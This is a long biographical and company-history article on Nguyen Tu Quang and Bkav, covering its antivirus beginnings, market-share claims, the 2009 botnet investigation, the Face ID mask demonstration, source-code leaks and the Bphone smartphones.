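# Nguyen Tu Quang: From a Student Antivirus Program to Bkav

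## How did a student's antivirus program become a company?

Nguyen Tu Quang (born 11 June 1975) is a Vietnamese engineer and businessman who founded Bkav, a Hanoi company that sells antivirus software and has also made smartphones, smart-home equipment and cameras. He is called Quang because Vietnamese people go by their given name, which comes last. He began the antivirus program as a student in 1995 and gave it away for ten years. Most computers in Vietnam ran it between 2000 and 2005, according to *Ngày 1,2 triệu thí sinh hỏi "Steve Jobs Việt Nam là ai?"* (2026), a profile on the technology site GenK. He became more widely known in May 2015, when his cries of "incredible" as he presented the company's first phone became a meme. In June 2026 the national school-leaving exam asked candidates how Vietnam could produce its own Steve Jobs, and so many people brought up Quang that Thanh Nam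 asked him why in *Hỏi ông Nguyễn Tử Quảng* (2026). Quang answered that they had watched his whole hard journey since his student days. *Từ sinh viên Bách khoa đến Chủ tịch Bkav* (Nguyễn, 2026) lists him as Bkav's founding chairman and a member of the prime minister's policy advisory council, and *Ông Nguyễn Tử Quảng* (Phan, 2026) still gives his title as chief executive in December 2026.

### Viruses and antivirus programs in the 1990s

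A computer virus is code that copies itself from one host to another and cannot run without a host. According to *20 years ago today what we can learn from the CIH virus* (2018), by the British security company Sophos, a user starts an infected program by mistake and the virus code runs first. The original program then runs as usual, so the user notices nothing odd. When Quang was a student, viruses in Vietnam spread on floppy disks. Some infected program files and others infected the boot sector, the first sector of a disk, which a computer reads as it starts up.

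Antivirus programs of that time compared the files on a disk with a library of "signatures", stretches of code that identified known viruses. To add a signature, someone first had to catch the virus and study its code. Kaspersky (2011), the founder of the Russian security company of the same name, recalls working this way at the start of his career, analysing each new strain and adding it to his program's database. He released the first public version free on diskettes in 1990–1991, several years before Quang did much the same in Hanoi.

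In *Cơ chế máy học chẩn đoán virus máy tính*, a Vietnamese paper on diagnosing computer viruses, Hoàng and Trương (2008) use set notation to describe the simplest case of detecting and removing a virus. Let T be the contents of a file and V the code of a known virus. The file has the virus if and only if V ⊆ T, meaning that all of V occurs inside T. To clean the file, the program removes V, leaving the original, T₀ = T \ V. If T = V, the file contains only the virus, so the program deletes everything. Hoàng and Trương apply this to viruses written as plain text scripts. Program files take more repair because the virus has usually changed the file's opening instructions so that its own code runs first, and the antivirus program has to restore the original instructions.

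The method is simple, but scanning takes longer as the amount of data and the number of samples grow, and it misses any virus that is not yet in the library. Someone therefore has to keep collecting viruses and releasing new versions for as long as people keep writing viruses.

Concept, a macro virus that appeared in 1995, spread through Microsoft Word documents. A macro is a small program that automates a task, and Word lets users store macros inside a document. Users normally start a macro with a command, but Word automatically runs macros with certain reserved names, for instance when a document opens. Hoàng and Trương distinguish macro viruses from ordinary macros by these automatic triggers. When someone opened a document containing Concept, the virus's macros copied themselves into Word's general template, and from there into documents the user saved afterwards.

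Macro viruses are in one respect easy to look for, because a document without macros cannot contain one. An antivirus program can delete the virus's macros and leave the text intact. But Hoàng and Trương found that their technique missed viruses in documents that also contained macros written by users. They proposed a setting in which the user declares that there are no such macros and agrees to let the program delete any macros it finds.

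Bkav credits the Concept virus with its program's early spread. In *History of computer virus* (2011), the company says proudly that it found "quite a simple solution" when nobody else in the world had a cure, and it dates nationwide use of the program from that moment. It does not describe the solution or give the month. A simple fix is plausible, since deleting a few macros removes the virus. The claim to have been ahead of the rest of the world is much harder to accept without a date, and the only evidence for it is the company's own account.

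### A program on floppy disks

Bkav is short for Bach Khoa AntiVirus. Bach Khoa ("polytechnic") is what Vietnamese people call Hanoi University of Science and Technology (HUST), where Quang was a third-year information technology student in 1995. According to the online newspaper VietNamNet, he had been in the mathematics class of a high school for gifted pupils, and the first version of the program dates from July 1995. Accounts differ on how many people wrote it. Quang says "I wrote antivirus software" in a television talk that Bkav (2019) published in English, but according to GenK he wrote it with a group of friends.

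To distribute the program, he took installation disks to two computing magazines, where anyone could copy them for free. GenK attributes the use of disks to the absence of the Internet in Vietnam at the time. However, *VNSeries* (2017), a history from the Asia-Pacific Internet registry APNIC, records that a research institute in Hanoi had made the country's first international connection in 1992, through the Australian National University. That connection linked research institutes and could not deliver a program to home computer owners.

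GenK also calls Bkav the first antivirus program in Vietnam. Tư (2026) does the same in a heading in *Ông Nguyễn Tử Quảng là ai?*, a profile on the business site CafeBiz, but the text under the heading says only that people consider Bkav the country's first antivirus software "on the network". Tư does not explain who these people are, or what the phrase means for a program that came on floppy disks. Neither profile compares Bkav's release date with that of any other program. Quang did not claim to be first in the 2019 talk, and the short biography in Bkav's *Mr. Nguyen Tu Quang elected Chairman of AI Development Committee* (2022) does not make the claim either.

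There was at least one other Vietnamese antivirus program, D2 Anti-virus, developed by Trương Minh Nhật Quang, who co-wrote the 2008 paper. Trương's paper on the 2013 version reports a test with a library of 615,880 signatures but doesn't say when D2 was first released. Without that date, nobody can tell which program came first. Bkav was certainly early and may have been first, but the profiles that repeat that claim give no evidence for it.

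### Lecturer, then director

Quang graduated in 1997, and HUST kept him on as a lecturer in computer engineering. He kept working on the program with other lecturers and students, all of them volunteers. During these years he also spent a few months working in Japan under an arrangement between HUST and the telecom company NTT Docomo, and was named one of the ten Outstanding Young Vietnamese Faces of 1998. In Bkav's *CEO Nguyen Tu Quang* (2020), he recalls telling a student newspaper in 1999 that Vietnamese people win alone and lose as a group. He says the idea came from his time in Japan and was one reason he built Bkav as a team.

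His plans grew after the CIH virus, also known as Chernobyl, which infected program files on Windows 95. On 26 April 1999 it destroyed data on millions of computers around the world. The damage came to a billion dollars, according to Bkav's history. A disk that cleans infected files is little help to people whose data is already gone. Tư reports that the attack made Quang realise how much network security mattered and gave him the idea that Vietnam needed a specialised centre to prepare for future attacks.

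Leaders at Hanoi University of Science and Technology (HUST) put Quang in charge of a center called Bkis when he was 26. Bkav's 2022 biography dates Bkis to December 2001, with Quang as director and nine other members. HUST's *Launching Bach Khoa Network and Security Solutions Joint Stock Company (BKIS JSC)* gives the date as 28 September 2001. One date may mark a formal decision and the other the start of work, but neither source explains the difference. The center's English name is "Center for Software and Cybersecurity Solutions" in the biography and "Bach Khoa Network Security Centre" in the university's account.

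Bkis had national ambitions, but legally it was a unit of a university, and it sold or provided services. The university lists the National Assembly Office, the Government Office, the phone operator Mobifone and the bank BIDV among those Bkis advised. Students could join Bkis's staff. Vu Ngoc Son, later Bkav's vice president for anti-malware, joined in his third year at HUST and got his first lessons about viruses from Quang, according to a profile that Bkav (2021) republished from its phone users' club.

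### Why a business

Quang says he founded a company because volunteers could no longer keep up with requests for free help. In the 2019 talk, he said the Internet took off in Vietnam in the 2000s and brought more computers, viruses and security problems. "We were overloaded, we lacked volunteers," he recalled.

According to Bkav's virus history, the Love Letter virus reached Vietnam in 2000, and Nimda, which spread between servers and ordinary computers by several routes, was still in many office networks in late 2002. On 12 August 2003 the Blaster worm made so many computers shut themselves down that, Bkav writes, Vietnamese users may never forget it. Under the signature method, lecturers and students working in their spare time had to analyse each of these viruses and release a new version of the program, while also taking calls from people whose machines had stopped working.

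People often discussed Vietnam's Enterprise Law in those years, and Quang concluded that a business was "the most scientific way" to continue. The company dates from 2004 and began selling the program in 2005. He expected the profits to pay for more support for the public.

Quang gave this account of why he started charging money 15 years later, so it deserves some caution. It agrees with what he told reporters in 2009, when he argued that good products need reinvestment, which depends on sales. He also said that his sole purpose before 2005 was to be useful, but that once the company was selling software, he came to believe Vietnamese products could compete with anyone's. That belief was behind the 2009 decision to make phones.

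### What users got for their money

Bkav offered free and paid versions side by side after 2005, the year in which most short accounts say the free period ended. A reporter for the news site DTiNews, in an article that Bkav (2009) reprinted, called this a period of "half sell, half give". The company dropped the free version in September 2009, when it launched BkavPro 2009 Internet Security for paying customers only. Existing customers moved to it at no extra charge, and Quang promised them answers at any hour from a contact centre in which Bkav had invested heavily. By then the company had more than 500 staff. The same reporter noted that Vietnamese IT specialists had long argued over the program's quality.

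Bkav later offered a free edition again. In *BkavPro 2012 released*, a thread on the Wilders Security forum, a user quotes Bkav's description of a free version with "partial update features" and wonders what that means. If it meant fewer virus samples, the difference was serious, because a scanner of this kind cannot detect viruses missing from its library. A later Bkav product list includes Bkav Home, which is free and has "essential features", and Bkav Pro, which costs 299,000 dong (roughly 12 US dollars) a year. VietNamNet reports that buyers of the 2024 edition get automatic updates and unlimited help from Bkav's experts.

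The fee therefore paid largely for work that the volunteers could no longer do. For most of the period, people who did not pay could still get a scanner, but only paying customers got the full service.

### Three founding dates and the university's share

Sources disagree on whether Bkav was founded in 1995, 2001 or 2004. The antivirus program dates from 1995, when the only people behind it were a student and perhaps some friends. In 2001 HUST set up Bkis, which gave the work a director, a staff and a place within the university. The company itself was not formed until 2004.

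The centre did not become the company at that point. *Việt Nam phát hiện “lỗ hổng” Google*, a Vietnamese report from 2008, still places Bkis at HUST, with Quang as its director and students doing the research. For some years he ran both a university centre and a private business in the same field. The company also used Bkis as its trademark until 2010, so news readers in those years would have had trouble telling the two apart.

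VietNamNet, writing after the 2015 phone launch, goes further and calls Bkav "a firm belonging to" the university. The university's own announcements suggest that the firm belonging to it was a different one, Bkis JSC. Hanoi University of Science and Technology announced in *BK –HOLDINGS established Bach Khoa Network and Security Solutions Joint Stock Company* that its holding company, BK-Holdings, had formed this joint stock company from the Bkis centre on 19 May 2012. It was the eighth member of the university's group of companies, and it provided security consulting and trained experts. Quang was its general director too. At the company's launch, the university's president, Nguyen Trong Giang, said the centre should have become a company sooner.

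HUST had a documented corporate tie to Bkis JSC from 2012, and before that it had the centre itself. In these accounts, neither the university nor Bkav mentions HUST holding shares in the 2004 company, which sells the antivirus program. VietNamNet may have confused the two firms, which shared a chief and, for a long time, a name. Bkav clearly drew its people, its early research and the first two letters of its name from HUST. The company's founding shareholder list could settle whether the university ever owned part of it.

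## What did Bkav do in computer security, and how well did its findings hold up?

For most of its history, Bkav has made its money from antivirus software. Nguyen (2020), in *Cybersecurity and information confidentiality are crucial parts of BKAV's DNA*, put the antivirus division's annual revenue at 105 billion dong (roughly 4.5 million US dollars), more than half of it profit. The parent company's profit in 2019 was only 11 billion dong, on revenue of around 200 billion.

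Bkav sells Bkav Pro to individuals and Bkav Endpoint to agencies and businesses (Bkav, 2021). An endpoint is a user's device, such as an office computer, through which an attacker can get into a larger network. Bkav also sells firewalls, trains staff from ministries and provinces in security, and runs an international hacking contest called WhiteHat Grand Prix. When VirusTotal (2022), a service that checks suspicious files with many antivirus engines, added Bkav's engine, it published a company description in which Bkav claims 86 million downloads and more than 20 million users in 234 countries and territories.

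Vu Ngoc Son, then Bkav's research director, said that most of its buyers were students, households and people without much knowledge of information technology, according to VietNamNet's *BKAV dominates anti-virus software market*. Two retailers agreed, and added that customers who knew computers tended to choose Kaspersky. In 2010 Bkav cost about twice as much as Kaspersky, which had just come down to 150,000 dong, and the Spanish program Panda sold for 110,000. One distributor attributed Bkav's popularity to good advertising and better after-sales service.

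### What the market-share figures measure

Bkav states on its website that 73.95% of businesses choose its antivirus software. Claims that it holds "over 70%" of the market probably come from the same figure. The Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry (VCCI) produced the figure in a 2010 survey of businesses in 63 provinces and cities. Bkav's website credits the VCCI but omits the year. VietNamNet's *Competition stiffer on anti-virus software market, customers benefit* (2010) gives the rounded results: 74% of businesses chose Bkav, 13% Kaspersky and 9% Norton. The survey was independent of Bkav, but it covered only businesses, so it left out the students and households who made up most of Bkav's buyers. It also counted firms, not copies sold.

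Bkav's own figures are higher. In 2011 Son said the company held more than 85% of the market, based on copies sold and activated at the biggest sales agents and supermarkets. Retailers gave VietNamNet lower numbers. At Tran Anh, one of the main chains selling Bkav, the program made up 55% of antivirus sales and Kaspersky 43%. The distributor An Phat sold 4,000 copies of Kaspersky a month and 10–15% more of Bkav, so Bkav had about 53% of their combined sales. At small shops Kaspersky sold best. Bkav was probably the market leader, but these sales don't support the 85% figure. In 2014 the company claimed 90% of the market in the north of the country, 85% in the centre and 80% in the south.

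A survey from 2010 is poor evidence about the market in 2026, but nobody seems to have published a more recent independent figure for antivirus software alone. The nearest is from a survey by Vietnam's National Cybersecurity Association (NCA). *Hơn 46% cơ quan, doanh nghiệp bị tấn công mạng* (2024) reports that the survey put the use of Vietnamese-made security products and services at 24.77%. If that is the share of organisations using any Vietnamese product, Bkav can't still have three quarters of them as customers. But if it is the Vietnamese share of all products in use, Bkav could have more customers than the figure suggests.

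### How good is the software?

Bkav's antivirus software has mostly, but not always, done well in independent tests. VietnamPlus' *Antivirus software passes malware test* reports that the British magazine Virus Bulletin gave three Bkis products its VB100 award in August 2010, after a test on Windows Vista. VietNamNet's *Bkav anti-virus software listed in world's top 10* reports that Bkav Home Plus came seventh out of 64 products in another of the magazine's tests, with 91.3 points out of 100, ahead of Kaspersky with 88.3. The testers used viruses collected over the three weeks before the makers submitted their programs and the week after. Viruses from that final week are harder to detect for a scanner that relies on signatures.

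The German laboratory AV-TEST gives up to six points each for protection, performance and usability. It gave Bkav only 3 for protection in October and December 2023. By October 2026 the protection score had risen to 5.5, and Bkav scored 6 for performance but 3.5 for usability, which mainly penalises false alarms. Bkav passed certification each time. In its publicity, Bkav (2025) also says that Microsoft named it among nine "trusted" security partners. Bkav describes these as makers whose products are fully compatible with Windows, so being listed is little evidence of how many viruses a product catches.

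The antivirus business's net profit fell nearly 90% in 2025, to 4.44 billion dong, according to Index.vn's *Audit reveals financial gaps at BKAV Pro* (2026). At the end of that year, another company in the group, Bkav JSC, owed it 415 billion dong in overdue loan principal and interest. The auditors warned that the antivirus company had set nothing aside in case the debt isn't repaid. A default on the full amount would wipe out its equity of about 266 billion dong.

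### The attacks of July 2009

Bkav is known abroad more for a few pieces of research than for its products. The best known concerns a botnet, a group of computers that someone has infected with malware and can control remotely, usually without the owners noticing. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, thousands of these infected computers, called zombies, send requests to a website at the same time until it's too overloaded to serve real visitors.

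On 7 July 2009 an attack of this kind began on websites in South Korea and the United States. The 26 targets included the sites of both countries' presidential offices, according to The Korea Times' *NK Ministry Behind July Cyber Attacks* (2009). Much of the malware spread through South Korean file-storage sites. Attackers had replaced the sites' download software with an infected version, so even computers with up-to-date Windows were infected. Kim (2009) reported that police traced the malware to two such sites.

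KrCERT, South Korea's computer emergency response team, sent a sample of the malware to Bkis, which belonged to the same Asia-Pacific network of response teams. Bkav's *Korea and US DDoS attacks* (2009), which Bkis published on 14 July, describes the investigation that followed. Bkis found that the botnet had eight command servers, which sent instructions hidden in a file called "flash.gif". Every three minutes, each zombie connected to one of the eight at random. Bkis took control of two of these servers and read their logs of which machines had connected. From these it counted 166,908 zombies in 74 countries. South Korea had the most, the United States was second and Vietnam was tenth. The logs also led Bkis to a ninth machine, a "master server" that controlled the other eight and had a British internet address. Bkis sent the address to the Korean and American response teams.

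Each time a zombie connected, it chose one of the eight servers at random, so it had a 6/8 chance of missing both captured servers. A computer that stayed on for an hour connected 20 times, and its chance of missing both every time was (6/8)²⁰, or about 0.3%. The logs should therefore have listed nearly every zombie that was on for an hour or more while the servers were keeping records.

Bkis called its count "exact", which overstates its precision if it was counting internet addresses, because a home computer's address can change from day to day and a whole office can share one. Bkis did not explain how it told one machine from another.

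Even so, Bkis's count has held up better than the estimates it replaced. The South Korean government had estimated the botnet at about 20,000 machines, and the American security company Symantec at 50,000. By 15 July officials in Seoul were citing 166,000 machines in 74 countries, according to AFP's *Cyber attacks came from Britain* (2009). That figure was presumably Bkis's. KrCERT later put the botnet at more than 150,000 machines, though it may have relied partly on the same logs.

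KrCERT's later analysis does change the picture of what the servers were for. In an ordinary botnet the attacker gives orders in real time, so defenders can stop an attack by blocking the command servers. The July malware already contained a list of targets and a timetable. Its three waves of attacks began at 6 p.m. Korean time on 7, 8 and 9 July, and from midnight on 10 July it began destroying data on some of the zombies' hard disks. KrCERT blocked command servers, but the attacks continued, and the only remedy was to clean the infected computers. The servers did pass on new code, including the part that destroyed data. But Bkis wrote of zombies connecting "to receive orders", which suggests closer control than the attackers had or needed.

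### Whose server was it?

Bkis drew a bold conclusion from the British address, writing that "the source of the attacks has been identified to be in UK" and that finding the hacker was "completely possible". Investigators can use an internet address to find a machine and its registered owner, but not to establish who was using it, and people who run botnets routinely work through computers they have broken into. Park Cheol-Soon of the Korea Communications Commission told AFP that the server did appear to have controlled the others, but that investigators needed to do more work to learn whether it was the attacker's own. He added that North Korea could still be responsible. An American expert quoted in SC Magazine's *Investigation of government DDoS attacks deepens* also warned that someone else might have taken over the master server.

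Nguyen Minh Duc, the Bkis researcher who wrote the report, was more careful when he spoke to AFP. He said the hacker could be anyone, anywhere in the world, "not just North Korea".

Lloyd Parry (2009) reported in *Brighton company involved in cyber attack on US and South Korea* that the address belonged to an internet television company in Brighton. In CIO's *Investigation into cyberattacks stretches around globe*, one of the company's owners, Tim Wray, said the machine was in Miami, in a data centre belonging to a partner company that prepared Latin American programmes and sent them to Britain over a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN is an encrypted link that can make a distant computer look like part of the local network, and Wray said this one had made the server appear to be his firm's. Wray had an obvious interest in shifting the blame, but a VPN would produce this kind of mistake.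 Virus Bulletin's *Korea DDoS surge mired in hype and confusion* (2009) also mentions researchers who thought the botnet's control servers might be in Florida. Bkav still says on its website that it traced the master server "in Britain", without mentioning Miami.

South Korean investigators later settled on a different address. In October 2009 the head of the country's spy agency reportedly told lawmakers that the attacks came from an address that North Korea's telecommunications ministry had leased from China, though the agency declined to confirm this (MyBroadband, *Cyberattack source revealed*, 2009). A year after the attacks, Jeong Seok-hwa, the police official in charge of the case, repeated the point about the leased address but said it "might be too early to conclude" that North Korea was behind them (Information Security News, 2010). This evidence has the same weakness as Bkis's,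 because it also rests on who held an address. Bkis had found one link in the chain but announced it as the source of the attacks.

### The dispute over method

In Vietnam, people argued more about whether Bkis should have taken over other people's servers than about where the server was. Bkis did not help its case by calling its actions "counter-attacks", a word The Hanoi Times repeated. The dispute was between Bkis and VNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, which is responsible for dealing with foreign teams when an attack crosses borders. According to SGGP, a newspaper in Ho Chi Minh City, they disagreed about whether Bkis was right to take control of the two servers, whether the South Koreans had officially asked it to act, and whether it had coordinated properly with VNCERT.

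Quang publicly defended the company's actions. On the second question, Bkis said that KrCERT had asked it to investigate. That was a reason to study the malware, but it doesn't settle the first question, since KrCERT could hardly give permission on behalf of the servers' owners. There was still a practical case for what Bkis did. The malware erased browsing histories on the zombies, which made the source of an infection hard to trace, so the server logs were among the few good records left. Without them, Bkis could not have produced its count or identified the master server. But breaking into a server risks damaging evidence or disrupting an innocent owner's business, and publishing the results within days lets the attacker know what investigators have found.

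After working with both sides, the Ministry of Information and Communications concluded on 28 July 2009 that Bkis's actions had been necessary. But it told Bkis to be more prudent, communicate better and take more care in releasing information, and required it to answer all the questions that foreign organisations had raised. The ministry had good reason to criticise how Bkis handled information, because the claim about Britain went far beyond the evidence. It also told VNCERT to improve its work as the national regulator and to be more careful about the official documents it issued.

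### The mask and the iPhone X

Bkav began trying to fool face recognition long before Apple adopted it. In December 2008 it announced that it could get past the face log-in on laptops from three manufacturers, and two months later it presented the work at Black Hat, a security conference in the United States.

The iPhone X went on sale on 3 November 2017 with Face ID, which unlocks the phone when the owner looks at it. The phone takes an infrared picture of the face and measures its shape with 30,000 invisible dots, and a neural network decides whether the face is real. Apple had said it trained the network on masks made by Hollywood professionals. One week after the launch, Bkav released a video in which a mask unlocked the phone. The mask combined a 3D-printed frame with handmade parts and flat printed images of the eyes. Bkav's *Face ID beaten by mask, not an effective security measure*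 (2017) put the mask's cost at about 150 dollars.

The difficult question was how many tries the mask took to unlock the phone. The phone requires a passcode after five failed matches, or if nobody has unlocked it for 48 hours. Face ID can also learn from new pictures of a face, so people asked whether Bkav had gradually trained the phone to accept the mask. Bkav said it had followed a rule of "absolutely no passcode" to rule this out. When asked how it had got the mask right within five attempts, Bkav replied that the limit mattered only for a real attack, and that this was a proof of concept. That doesn't explain how the researchers avoided entering the passcode during many hours of failed attempts.

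*A Researcher Says He Fooled Face ID on Apple’s iPhone X* (2017), a Reuters story carried by Fortune, describes several demonstrations that a Reuters reporter watched. Bkav's vice president, Ngo Tuan Anh, unlocked a phone with his own face and then with the mask, which appeared to work each time. But Anh declined to register his face again from scratch and then try the mask, because refining the mask and finding the right angle could take up to nine hours. Apple declined to comment and referred journalists to its page on how Face ID works.

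Other reporters and experts were more doubtful, mostly about whether the trick mattered. The American broadcaster NPR could not verify the trick, and *Wired* magazine had failed to fool Face ID with elaborate masks of its own, according to KQED's *Security firm says extremely creepy mask cracks iPhone X's Face ID*. Paul Norris of the security company Tripwire complained that Bkav had not disclosed how many attempts it had made. In Johnson (2017), *Security company says a mask fooled Face ID on iPhone X*, he pointed out that a thief would need a detailed map of the owner's face and would have to succeed within five tries and 48 hours. Terry Ray of the security company Imperva thought Face ID was "probably just fine" for most people.

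Bkav answered some of this on 27 November with a second mask, which cost about 200 dollars. Bkav said its researchers turned on the phone's strictest settings, registered the owner's face and held up the mask straight away, and the phone unlocked at once. If the video is accurate, it rules out the possibility that the phone had learned to accept the mask, though Bkav ran the test itself on its own phone.

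Bkav called the second mask an "artificial twin". Apple already advised people with an identical twin to use a passcode if they were worried, so it accepted that a close enough likeness could unlock the phone. The risk depends on how hard it is for a stranger to make one. Bkav said that hidden cameras could photograph someone in a few seconds as they entered a room and that software could turn the pictures into a 3D model, but it did not demonstrate this on someone who wasn't cooperating. After the first mask, it had warned only people such as heads of state and billionaires. After the second, it told everyone to stop using Face ID for business transactions, but one more video was thin evidence for such a broad warning.

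More generally, Quang said that AI is made by people and performs only as well as their experience allows, so anyone with more experience can get past it. He thought AI should supplement a security system and never be its only basis. He and his colleagues recommended fingerprints as the best biometric method. Bkav was selling its own smartphone by then, and it addressed the question of whether it was disparaging a competitor. It replied that it had been doing security research since before it made phones, which is true but doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

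### Breaches of Bkav's own systems

On 4 August 2021, someone using the name "chunxong" claimed on Raidforums, a site where hackers traded stolen data, to have broken into Bkav's servers. The seller asked for a total of $250,000 for the source code of several Bkav products, according to *Cybersecurity firm Bkav source codes leaked, put on sale for $250,000* (Luu, 2021). The antivirus and similar programs were priced at $10,000 to $30,000 each, and an AI program at $100,000. Attackers can search source code, the human-readable text of a program, for weaknesses or ways to avoid detection.

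Two days later Bkav confirmed that the code was its own. It said the code was old, that customers were not at risk, and that a former employee had used registration information to get into the company's internal chat and take screenshots. The seller denied ever working for Bkav. On 8 August the same account posted what appeared to be messages from that chat, written only a few days before the sale began. It later posted a video of the alleged break-in. Bkav said it was still investigating and would not comment further.

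The recent messages show that somebody still had access to the chat, but they don't show that the code was new. They also fit Bkav's account that the former employee had been doing this for more than a year. That account is a weak defence for a security company, because it means someone who had left could read internal messages all that time and nobody stopped them.

A smaller leak followed in December, when someone published personal data from a website that Bkav used to collect reports about its products (Luu, 2021, *Cybersecurity firm Bkav confirms 200 users’ data leaked*). This time Bkav blamed its own mistake in setting up the site, which was supposed to run on Amazon's cloud. It said it had exposed the email addresses, and possibly the phone numbers, of around 200 customers, and apologised to them.

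## Why did Bkav move into phones, smart homes and cameras, and what came of it?

Bkav's first piece of hardware was an automatic flushing device for men's toilets. Quang received a patent for it in about 2004, and in an interview that Bkav (2021) republished, he says the device unexpectedly led the company to smart-home equipment, phones and cameras. In Viet Nam News' *BKAV puts faith in tapping high-end phone market* (2017), he starts with a 2003 visit to Japan, where he was excited to see houses that controlled everything automatically. After he returned, Bkav began to make smart-home devices. Quang says they did very well for such a small market, but he gives no sales figures.

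In 2009, Bkav decided to make smartphones. Quang saw this as a chance to turn a software firm into a technology group, and he also wanted to prove his claims for Vietnamese products. He said in the 2019 talk that Bkav published that few people had believed those claims, and he thought a phone would be more convincing than software because people could carry it around and judge it for themselves.

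Bkav was a software company that knew very little about hardware. Quang told Viet Nam News that the major manufacturers refused to work with it for the first three years, and that the small firms it turned to were unprofessional. His engineers struggled to fit the mainboard, the circuit board that holds the main chips. Then the American company Qualcomm agreed to supply chipsets.

### The first Bphone

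Quang presented the Bphone in Hanoi on 26 May 2015 to an audience of 2,000. Bkav (2015) called it "the world's smartphone masterpiece". The phone had a 5-inch full-HD screen, a 13-megapixel camera and a 2,600 mAh battery. The 16 GB version cost 9.99 million dong (about 455 US dollars), and the gold-plated 128 GB version cost 20.19 million. The 64 GB version cost either 12.69 or 12.96 million, depending on the report.

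Other Vietnamese brands sold phones for 2.5–3 million dong, according to VietNamNet, while the cheapest Bphone cost nearly as much as an iPhone 6 or a Sony Xperia Z3. Quang told VietNamNet that a latecomer had to make better products than its rivals to win recognition. Lam Nguyen, Vietnam country manager of the market research firm IDC, said in Nikkei Asian Review's *Enter Bkav* that Bkav would need a stronger ecosystem and more than one device to compete with Apple.

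Sales started online a week after the launch, but the company soon had trouble delivering. People who ordered on the first day were still waiting for their phones on 10 June, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnamese maker of Bphone wants to rival Apple, Samsung, despite domestic troubles* (2015). Meanwhile, a Bkav executive was talking about challenging Apple and Samsung abroad.

Quang had also called the Bphone the safest phone of its kind in the world because it came with Bkav's antivirus software, but he had offered little evidence for this. People soon rooted it, which means they gained the full control over the operating system that a manufacturer normally withholds. This suggests that the phone was not unusually well protected, though it doesn't show that a stranger could break into one remotely, since owners have rooted many Android phones.

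The local press was sceptical from the start, and much of the public laughed at the launch of the first Bphone. Two years later Quang said the phone was "not really successful". Thanh Duy called it a sales failure in *Bphone back on shelves from September 15 after one-month ordering suspension* (2017).

### Bphone 2017 and the later models

Bkav launched its second phone, the Bphone 2017, on 8 August 2017 at nearly 9.8 million dong (about 440 dollars). This time a major retailer, Mobile World, sold the phone. Quang described it to Viet Nam News as a luxury product, but on a talk show that month, which Bkav published, he said the company had lowered the specification to suit an upper-mid-range price. Bkav also showed a more powerful model, the Bphone Gold, at the launch but did not sell it in Vietnam. Quang said Bkav was making it for a partner in Dubai.

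He also said Bkav lost several million dong, or around 200 dollars, on every Bphone 2017, so each phone cost the company about 640 dollars. He accepted the loss because he thought a brand that began with cheap phones would get stuck selling them. His example was the Chinese maker Oppo, which sold well in Vietnam but, he said, struggled when it raised its prices by just 300,000 dong. He expected Bkav to need 10–15 years to establish itself, according to Hanoi Times' *BKAV's big ambition in spending 22 million USD to make Bphone*.

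The strategy made some sense, since brands find it hard to move upmarket. But Apple and Samsung can spread the cost of designing a phone over millions of sales, while Bkav had the same kind of costs and far fewer buyers. If it lost money on each phone, selling more would have increased its losses until production costs fell.

Bkav and Mobile World stopped taking orders in late August and resumed on 15 September. Quang said demand had exceeded the company's expectations and Bkav was increasing production. He refused to say how many phones it had sold, saying people would misunderstand the number, which was "too small" to compare with Apple's or Samsung's. Without the number, the shortage is poor evidence of popularity, because a company that makes few phones can run out quickly.

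The only sales total comes from GSMFind's *Bphone phone brand*, an undated page on a phone-listing site. It puts combined sales of the first three generations at under 100,000 and the Bphone's market share below 1%. The page cites no source, so the total deserves little weight, though it fits with Quang's reluctance to give a sales figure.

The Bphone B86 followed the third generation in May 2020. At the launch Quang promised the best specifications at an affordable price, a change from the talk of luxury in 2017. VietNamNet reports that he claimed the B86 could find lost devices and that no other manufacturer in the world had been able to do this. As reported, the claim is wrong, because Apple and Google had for years offered ways to find a lost phone. Quang may have meant something narrower, such as finding a phone after a thief had wiped it.

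A later VietNamNet report says that by early 2024 Bphones had disappeared from the big retail chains and even from second-hand shops. It also mentions faults in the operating system and battery. *Bkav Pro của ông Nguyễn Tử Quảng báo lãi 1 tỷ đồng* (Yên Chi, September 2026) reports that there were still few in the usual shops. Bkav still includes the Bphone in its online product list and does not seem to have announced that it is discontinuing the phone.

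Vingroup, one of Vietnam's largest conglomerates, also failed in the phone business. It founded the phone maker VinSmart in 2018 and sold phones at much lower prices than Bkav, including one for 600,000 dong. VinSmart stopped making phones in May 2021, so lower prices might not have saved Bkav's phone business either.

### How Vietnamese was the phone?

Bkav printed "Designed by Bkav, Made in Vietnam" on the Bphone 2017. Quang said the company did the research, the mechanical and electronic design and the software itself. It also made moulds in its own factory for injecting plastic and for punching the small steel pieces that hold components in place. He said this made design changes faster, because he could call the factory to change a detail and have a new sample the next day.

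The phone's parts came mostly from abroad. Hanoi Times reports that 54% of the components were Japanese, 23% American and 0.9% Chinese, with the rest from Europe and South Korea. That leaves no share for Vietnam, though Bkav may not have counted the parts it shaped itself as components. The report also does not specify whether the percentages refer to the number of parts or their value. Quang often mentions the 0.9% from China, but buyers can't tell from that figure how much of the phone was Vietnamese.

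The software was also partly Bkav's own. The company called the first Bphone's operating system, BOS, its own, but according to a launch report that Bkav reposted, it was based on Google's Android Lollipop. The BChrome browser apparently came from the open-source code behind Google Chrome. Bkav added its antivirus program and an online storage service, BDrive.

Using foreign parts and Android doesn't make the slogan false, since Apple also buys parts from many countries and most phone makers build on Android. The Bphone differed from the phones Samsung already assembled in Vietnam in huge numbers because a Vietnamese company owned and designed it. Quang went further when he told Viet Nam News that the phone was "fully made in Việt Nam" and that Bkav could do everything Apple and Samsung did. But Bkav depended on Qualcomm for the chipset, while Apple and Samsung both design processors of their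 own.

### Six years, eight years and a trillion dong

Accounts of how long the Bphone took and what it cost differ mainly because they cover different periods.

| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | From the decision in 2009 to the first phone in May 2015 | Bkav |
| Since September 2010 | From the start of the project to the same launch | VietNamNet |
| "More than 1,500 days" | Engineers' work on the first phone | Bkav |
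| Eight years and 500 billion dong (22 million dollars) | From 2009 to August 2017, including the first two phones | Viet Nam News |
| 1 trillion dong | All spending on the Bphone up to early 2022 | VietNamNet |

About 1,700 days passed between September 2010 and the launch, so the second and third figures agree. Viet Nam News says that Bkav spent eight years and 500 billion dong on its "first" phone, but "first" must be a slip, since the interview is about the Bphone 2017. TheLEADER (2017) says Bkav had invested the same sum in the Bphone since 2009, without making a profit from it.

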